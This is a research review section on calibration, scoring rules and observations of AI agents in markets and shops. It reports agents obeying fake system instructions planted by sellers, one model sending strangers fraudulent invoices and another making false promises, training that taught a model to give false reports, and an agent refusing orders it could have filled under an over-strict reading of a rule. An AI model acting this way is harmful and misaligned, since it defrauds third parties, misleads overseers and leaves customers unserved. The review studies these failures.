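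*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) shows that models can seem to obey a threshold rule when they are responding to the prompt's wording. Moon tested 12 versions of four small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that told the models to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of questions they declined from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, increasing the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the share by 0.8 percentage points rather than raising it.

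Overconfidence does not fully explain this, because the models failed to apply the rule even when they didn't have to estimate the probability themselves. Moon also gave them a candidate answer, told them the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to submit it under the rule. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, they averaged 0.04. These models are small, and the four larger models that Kalai and colleagues tested did respond to the threshold, though not enough.

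Barkan and colleagues judged models' decisions more favourably. They offered models a series of nine programming contracts, each of which paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, and chose tasks so that each model could complete about half of them. The models' choices were roughly rational given their own estimates of their chances of success, but those estimates were too high, so they took on too much work. The penalty was always $1, so the experiment does not show whether the models would have responded to a larger one.

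Some models learned from their losses. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had cut its acceptance rate to about half, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 was also shown its failures, but it kept accepting contracts and earned about nothing. Sonnet did not get better at telling feasible tasks from impossible ones. It could do this to some extent from the start, but at first it accepted nearly every contract.

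### Using the score as a training reward

A scoring rule has a more direct effect during training, when the reward changes the model itself. Damani and colleagues trained two versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on questions that required combining facts from several documents. They rewarded one version only for right answers and the other for both right answers and calibration. The two versions were almost equally accurate, at 63.0% and 62.1%. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and actual success, was 0.37 for the first and 0.03 for the second.

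On unfamiliar kinds of questions, the gap was 0.46 after ordinary training, 0.40 with no such training, and 0.21 after training with the combined reward. Ordinary rewards therefore made overconfidence worse. The scoring rule reduced it, but much less reliably on tasks the model had not practised.

Agents take many steps before anyone can tell whether they have succeeded. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 agent state at every step how likely it was to finish a simulated household task, and scored each statement against the final result. The calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and the agent completed as many tasks as before. From its first step, the agent could recognise which tasks it was likely to fail, but it was much worse at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. B would need the second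 skill if its agent normally reads such contracts correctly and has misread just this one. Each version went through live training only once, so some of the differences between rewards could be luck.

Hathidara tried several scoring formulas on recorded attempts at online shopping tasks and found that they worked about equally well, including the absolute-error rule, which rewards agents for exaggerating. But the comparison measured only whether successful attempts received higher confidence than failed ones. An agent that exaggerates consistently can pass that test, so the result is no reason to prefer an improper rule when the confidence number itself matters.

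Training can also go wrong if the payments are badly balanced. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, study rewards that pay a fixed amount for a statement nobody can check and a larger amount for one that survives a check. In one case, a small model received a sure payment for "I don't know" or a larger one for a right answer to a school maths problem. When it answered, it was right about 70% of the time. According to their formula, "I don't know" pays more on average than answering once the sure payment exceeds 70% of the payment for a right answer, which is equivalent to a fine of about 2.3 for a wrong answer. A model trained well beyond that point can stop answering almost entirely, even on problems it could have solved.

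In another case, models inspected computer programs. They received a fixed reward for calling a program correct, and a larger one for calling it faulty and supplying an input on which it failed. When the larger reward was still too low, the models learned to call faulty programs correct. When it was about three times the break-even level, they called roughly half of the correct programs faulty. In a similar logic task, the researchers could still read the truth from the internal activity of a model that had stopped reporting it. Training had taught that model to give false reports, which a designer who saw only the reports could easily mistake for confident errors.

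### Correcting reports by track record

A designer who has seen the overconfident agent's results can correct its reports without changing its beliefs. If its claims of 95% have been right 60% of the time, the designer reads 95% as 60%. With a fine of 3, the corrected figure is below the 75% threshold, so the designer declines to answer on the agent's behalf and saves an average of 0.6 per question.

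Kaddour and colleagues applied this method to GPT-5.2-Codex. They fitted a curve that converted the model's stated confidence into success rates, which cut its calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. Prompting the model to look for bugs before estimating reduced the error only to 0.30 and cost more than twice as much per task. But the model's original estimates barely distinguished good work from bad, and such a curve cannot add information, so the corrected estimates must stay close to the average success rate of 35%. They are accurate enough to show a deployer that the work needs checking, but they are of little help in choosing which pieces to check first.

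The bug hunt lowered the confidence of Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro more on failed work than on successful work, so it may have added information that a curve could not. With only 100 tasks, though, neither difference was statistically clear.

A correction can also use more than the agent's stated confidence. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) trained a simple separate model on features of an agent's full sequence of actions, and it gave better confidence estimates than the alternatives on eight sets of tasks. This approach requires records of the agent's actions, which a deployer can collect but an auctioneer who receives only a bid usually can't.

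A track record from one kind of task may not hold for another. Moon corrected models' confidence using general trivia questions, then applied the correction to a different set of factual questions. On that second set, a threshold of 75% worked less well than offering the models the words "I abstain". A correction learned from telecoms licences might also fail on mining licences.

All of this assumes that somebody eventually learns the truth. *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) considers a buyer who never learns it, such as a firm that pays several agents to label images. The buyer pays each agent according to how its report compares with the others'. The payments start out generous and shrink as the buyer learns how the reports usually relate. With high probability, honest reporting is each agent's best choice, provided that the others are honest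 and all of them are rational.

Han and colleagues also prove that an agent that consistently swaps labels is as informative as an honest one. If an agent always reported five-year terms as nine years and nine-year terms as five, a buyer who knew this could reverse its reports. B's agent is harder to correct because it reads nine when the term is nine and sometimes also when the term is five. Comparing its report with those of other agents that run on the same model would not help, because they may all report nine.

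### Bets between agents

A designer can have agents bet against one another instead of paying them for forecasts. In the scheme that Pennock and colleagues analyse, each participant stakes $1 and states a probability. Each participant's profit is its score minus the others' average score, so the profits add up to zero and the organiser pays nothing.

Suppose the overconfident agent says 95% and a sound one says 60% about the same event, which happens 60% of the time. Under the quadratic rule, the overconfident agent loses an average of 0.1225 per bet to the other, yet each expects to win 0.1225. The standard guarantee, that everyone will want to take part and report honestly, depends on this kind of disagreement. It assumes that participants don't revise their beliefs when they learn that someone is willing to bet against them.

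Fully rational participants who started from the same information would draw that conclusion and refuse to bet, leaving the organiser with no forecasts. Pennock and colleagues study participants with limited reasoning (level-k), some of whom still bet because they are overconfident about their own reasoning. If the decision to take part does not depend on which way a participant's evidence points, those who take part report honestly, but participation falls towards zero as their reasoning deepens.

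A confidently wrong agent is a reliable participant in this scheme because it reports what it believes and pays for its errors. If its deployer gives it a fixed budget, it will eventually run out of money. But it loses money only when other participants disagree with it. If all the participants run on the same model and report 95%, they all get the same score and none of them loses money, however wrong they are.

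### Bonuses and deposits

Overconfidence also changes what an agent or its deployer will agree to. Suppose a contractor will accept a job for an expected payment of 60. If failure pays nothing, a contractor that knows it succeeds 60% of the time needs a bonus of 100 for success. One that believes it will succeed 95% of the time accepts a bonus of just over 63. If its true success rate is 60%, the buyer pays about 38 per job on average, which is about 22 less than the contractor would have accepted had it known that rate.

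Luís Santos-Pinto (2008) and Leonidas de la Rosa (2011) studied contracts for overconfident people, whose effort depends on their pay. Santos-Pinto showed that a worker's inflated self-image always benefits an employer who can observe effort, and may help or hurt one who cannot. De la Rosa showed that workers who overrate their chances of success like payments that depend on it, which favours steep bonuses, but those who overrate how much their effort matters will work hard for a small bonus. In his model, moderate overconfidence leads to weaker incentives, and strong overconfidence leads to steeper ones that leave the worker with too much risk.

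Only part of this applies to AI agents. A deployer usually decides how long a model may reason and which tools it may use, so a bonus can do little to increase effort. The bet on success still applies, and a buyer can use it to profit from the other side's mistake. Like the seller in the licence auction, such a buyer has no financial reason to correct that mistake.

With a deposit, the contractor pays before the job instead of after a failure, but the calculation is the same. If it earns a fee *F* for success and forfeits a deposit *D* for failure, it should accept the job when its confidence exceeds *D*/(*F* + *D*). A fine of *D*/*F* times the fee sets the same threshold. A deposit of three times the fee therefore requires 75% confidence, and the overconfident agent still accepts. The advantage of a deposit is that the buyer already holds the money, which matters when the firm behind an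 agent might disappear.

### Who responds to the payment

A deployed language model has no money to lose, so it encounters a fine only as text in its prompt. The models in these tests responded to that text weakly or not at all. The financial effect falls on the deployer, who can compare the agent's claims with its results.

That comparison is quick if the claims are extreme. An agent that is right 60% of the time makes about four errors in ten questions. If it were really right 95% of the time, it would make four or more errors in only about one in a thousand sets of ten. With a fine of 3 per error, the deployer would have lost about 6 over those ten questions instead of gaining the expected 8. The deployer can then switch models, pay a person for a second reading, or set a threshold outside the model, as Wang and colleagues did.

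Insurance can reveal the problem even earlier. An insurer that has tested the agent and found that it errs 40% of the time would have to charge at least 1.2 per question to cover a fine of 3. A deployer that trusts the agent's stated confidence of 95% would expect a fair premium of 0.15. Since a right answer earns only 1, the deployer can see from a premium of 1.2 that the agent is not worth using at this fine. The premium has to depend on the agent's record, though, because a deployer with cheap cover has less reason to test the agent.

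Charging the deployer also makes the exact size of the fine less important. A fine of 3 cannot deter the overconfident agent, but it can deter a deployer that knows the agent's true success rate is 60%. A deployer with a 90% agent still earns 0.6 per question, and the fine never has to exceed 19. This requires deployers to know their agents' records, which is a much weaker requirement than agents knowing their own success rates.

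This approach fails when mistakes take years to surface. B might not discover that the licence runs for five years until it expires, and by then its agent could have bid on a hundred other licences. A deployer can avoid that delay by testing the agent on old contracts whose terms are already settled, and a charge for errors gives the deployer a reason to do so before the first bid.

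## Observations of AI agents in simulated and real markets

A deployer can only correct for an overconfident agent after seeing how often it is wrong. Researchers have begun to record these errors by letting agents buy, sell and set prices in markets over many steps. Some of these markets are simulated, so the researchers decide what each purchase is worth and can measure mistakes exactly.

### Ordering dinner in a simulated market

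In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a market in which language-model agents acted for up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer might want certain dishes from a restaurant with parking. An order that met every requirement was worth twice the average price of the dishes, and any other order was worth nothing. For dishes that cost $20 on average, a customer who paid $20 gained $20 if the restaurant had parking and lost $20 if it did not.

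When the agents received the three best matches for each request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the greatest possible gain for customers. They did worse when they had to search for themselves. Increasing the number of search results from 3 to 100 reduced customers' total gains by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many results they received.

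Every model also favoured the first offer it received, accepting it 60% to 100% of the time. Bansal and colleagues report that responding first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage, although when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, it accepted the first offer only 4.5 times as often as the third (60% against 13.3%).

Taking the first offer can be harmless. If all the offers are identical, as the businesses were in a related test of search order, the customer loses nothing by taking the first. If suitable offers are spread evenly between $15 and $25, waiting for the cheapest of three saves $2.50 on average. The customer loses more when the agent accepts an unsuitable offer because it came first. Bansal and colleagues suspect that this explains part of the harm from long lists, since an agent that writes to more unsuitable businesses is more likely to hear from one of them first.

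A market operator could counter this bias without knowing its cause. Stock exchanges have a similar problem with traders who compete to be microseconds faster. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) describes a remedy that treats all orders within a short interval as simultaneous. A marketplace could hold offers for a minute and then show them together. The stronger models might well compare them properly, because GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed almost no preference for any position in a list of search results. The much smaller Qwen3 4B picked the third of three identical businesses 57% to 67% of the time, so the operator should also shuffle the offers.

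Some businesses in the simulation lied by advertising invented awards and reviews, warning of food poisoning at rival restaurants, or inserting fake system instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3 4B often paid the dishonest business, and the fake instructions often diverted all of their payments. When such a lie works, the same trade contains a strategic misreport by the seller and a confident error by the buyer's agent. An operator could protect weak agents without improving the agents themselves by verifying awards before displaying them.

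### Bargaining on behalf of colleagues

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded real belongings on behalf of 69 employees. In December 2025, the employees told Claude in short interviews what they wanted to buy and sell. Each had a budget of $100, and their agents negotiated without asking for approval. The agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total.

Anthropic ran the market four times with the same people and goods, but goods changed hands after only one run. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. This random assignment provides the comparison group that most reports from real markets lack. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers, when the average price was about $20. Opus sold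 a broken folding bike for $65 in one run, and Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38 in another.

It is harder to say whether Haiku made a mistake. It may have misjudged the price, or judged it correctly but bargained badly. The buyer gained the $27 that the seller lost, so the total value of the trade was the same. Without knowing what the bike was worth to each of them, nobody can tell which price was closer to right.

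One agent made a more obvious mistake when it bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had. This happened in the run that led to actual exchanges, in which every agent used the stronger model. The agent had judged his taste well, but the interview had lasted less than ten minutes and the agent could not ask him anything later.

People with weaker agents mostly didn't notice their disadvantage. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, deals by Haiku averaged 4.06 and deals by Opus 4.05, though an average near 4 could come from deals that were unfair in opposite directions. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku. Chance could easily produce that split, but 28 people are too few to rule out that some could tell the difference.

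Any scheme that charges deployers for their agents' errors and expects them to switch to better agents has a problem when deployers can't tell that their agent did badly. A deployer can count wrong answers once the correct ones are known, but a seller whose agent gets $38 for a bike never learns that another agent would have gotten $65.

### Running a shop

Agents that run a business make many kinds of decisions and mistakes. In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in real businesses, put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small office shop for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* lists the agent's errors. It passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online. For a time, it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. It also quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost. The cubes caused the shop's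 steepest loss, so the size of the purchase evidently didn't make the agent more careful. When an employee pointed out that nearly all the shop's customers qualified for its staff discount, the agent announced an end to discount codes, then brought them back within days.

Newer agents have also failed to retain what they learned. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Gemini agent running a Stockholm café for Andon Labs that ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. In about a month it spent over $16,000 of its $21,000 budget and took in $5,700. Andon Labs suspects that earlier orders had dropped out of the text the model could see. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that an agent managing a San Francisco shop had to be reminded of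 a policy it had written itself before it dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. An agent that loses its observations can repeat a mistake long after the evidence has shown it to be wrong, a case that Berk-Nash equilibrium does not cover.

The businesses' losses are weaker evidence of error than the individual decisions are. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*, reports that by November the café was still recording fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that the cost of running the model often matched or exceeded the day's revenue. But the café and the San Francisco shop also pay rent and wages, and a human manager might have lost money in the same locations.

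The most recent test, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, gives results for 15 real online businesses, five for each of three current models. The businesses opened on November 30 with $1,000 each, according to Faisal (2026) in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*.

| Model | Total sales | Average loss | Range of losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 | $18–254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 | $95–503 |
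| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 | $130–311 |

These losses exclude the cost of running the models. GPT-6.2 Astra came first by spending little, and an agent that did nothing would have beaten all 15 businesses. The ranking is therefore weak evidence of which model makes the fewest mistakes. Also, 77 hours is a short time to build a profitable business.

Results in simulations are much better. On Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, which simulates a year of running a vending machine, the earlier GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515. The two tests differ in length and type of business, so the gap does not measure how much simulations overstate agents' performance. The gap is still a good reason not to estimate an agent's losses from a simulation alone.

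### Where the errors came from

A bad decision can come from a lie, a slip, a wrong guess about other players, or a false belief about the facts or rules. The table sorts errors from the simulations and businesses by these causes. One is from Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), in which seven agents with $300 each earned nothing in 72 hours.

| What the agent did | Likely source | What remains uncertain |
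|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 sent customers to a payment account that did not exist | False belief about a fact | Why it invented the account |
| GPT-6.2 Astra turned away customers it could have served within the 24 hours allowed | False belief about a rule | Whether it was just being cautious |
| The café's Gemini agent ordered far more supplies than it needed | False belief about past orders | Whether lost memory was the cause |
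| Qwen3 14B criticised its own wrong actions while carrying them out | Slip | Whether it was confused about its role |
| Agents in the simulated market took the first offer | Wrong guess about later offers, or habit | What they expected to receive |
| Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices for over $12,000 for work it had not done | Strategic misreport | Whether it expected anyone to pay |
| Gemini 4 Neon promised customers things it did not have | Lie or false belief | What it believed at the time |

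The errors that are easiest to classify come from false beliefs about facts or rules, but this may be because an invented bank account is more interesting to report than a price that is 5% too low. The reports also rarely include the number of correct decisions, so they can't provide the error rates needed for a model such as quantal response.

The discounts do not fit the fourfold division. Anthropic suspects they came from Claude's training to be helpful, which made it behave more like a friend than a shopkeeper. If so, the agent may have known it was giving money away. In that case, a minimum price would help, but better information would not.

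### What the safeguards changed

A second instalment of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes several changes to the office shop. The agent now had to check prices and delivery times before quoting, and it could always see what it had paid for its stock. It could collect payment before ordering, which protected it from non-payment. It had no access to a payment interface, so a person had to be involved in every purchase.

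Quoted prices and waiting times rose to more realistic levels, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic considers the required checks one of the most effective changes. But the shop also moved from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and employees grew tired of pressing for discounts. There was no second shop that kept the old rules, so nobody can say how much each safeguard contributed.

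Older evidence suggests that a simple rule against losses can make up for poor judgement. Aldridge recounts a 1993 study by Gode and Sunder in which traders that bid at random achieved nearly as much of the possible gains from trade as people did, but only when the rules stopped them from trading at a loss. A shop can apply such a rule because it has a record of what its stock cost. An auctioneer can't do the same for firm B, because the only value available would be the 45 that B's agent reports.

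Anthropic also gave the shopkeeper a manager, a second agent that ran on the same model and had to approve its financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But the manager approved about eight of every nine requests for lenient treatment, tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits, so much of the generosity continued in other forms. Both agents were also ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, until an employee told them that US law bans onion futures. As Aldridge points out, Gode and Sunder's reassuring result assumes that traders' errors are independent. A reviewer that runs on the same model as the agent it checks is likely to miss the same things, so their errors are unlikely to be independent.

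Spending limits cap the deployer's losses but do not limit the harm an agent can do to others. Qwen 3.8 started with $300 and billed strangers for more than $12,000. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices immediately. To prevent this, a deployer would need a separate limit on invoices or a person to approve them.

Rules meant to protect customers can cause errors. Andon Labs required all 15 online businesses to deliver within 24 hours and make refunds easy. Since every business had the same rules, the results can't show whether easy refunds helped customers. GPT-6.2 Astra lost some business because it read the delivery rule so strictly that it refused orders it could have filled. An operator who adds a rule like this should test how each model interprets it.
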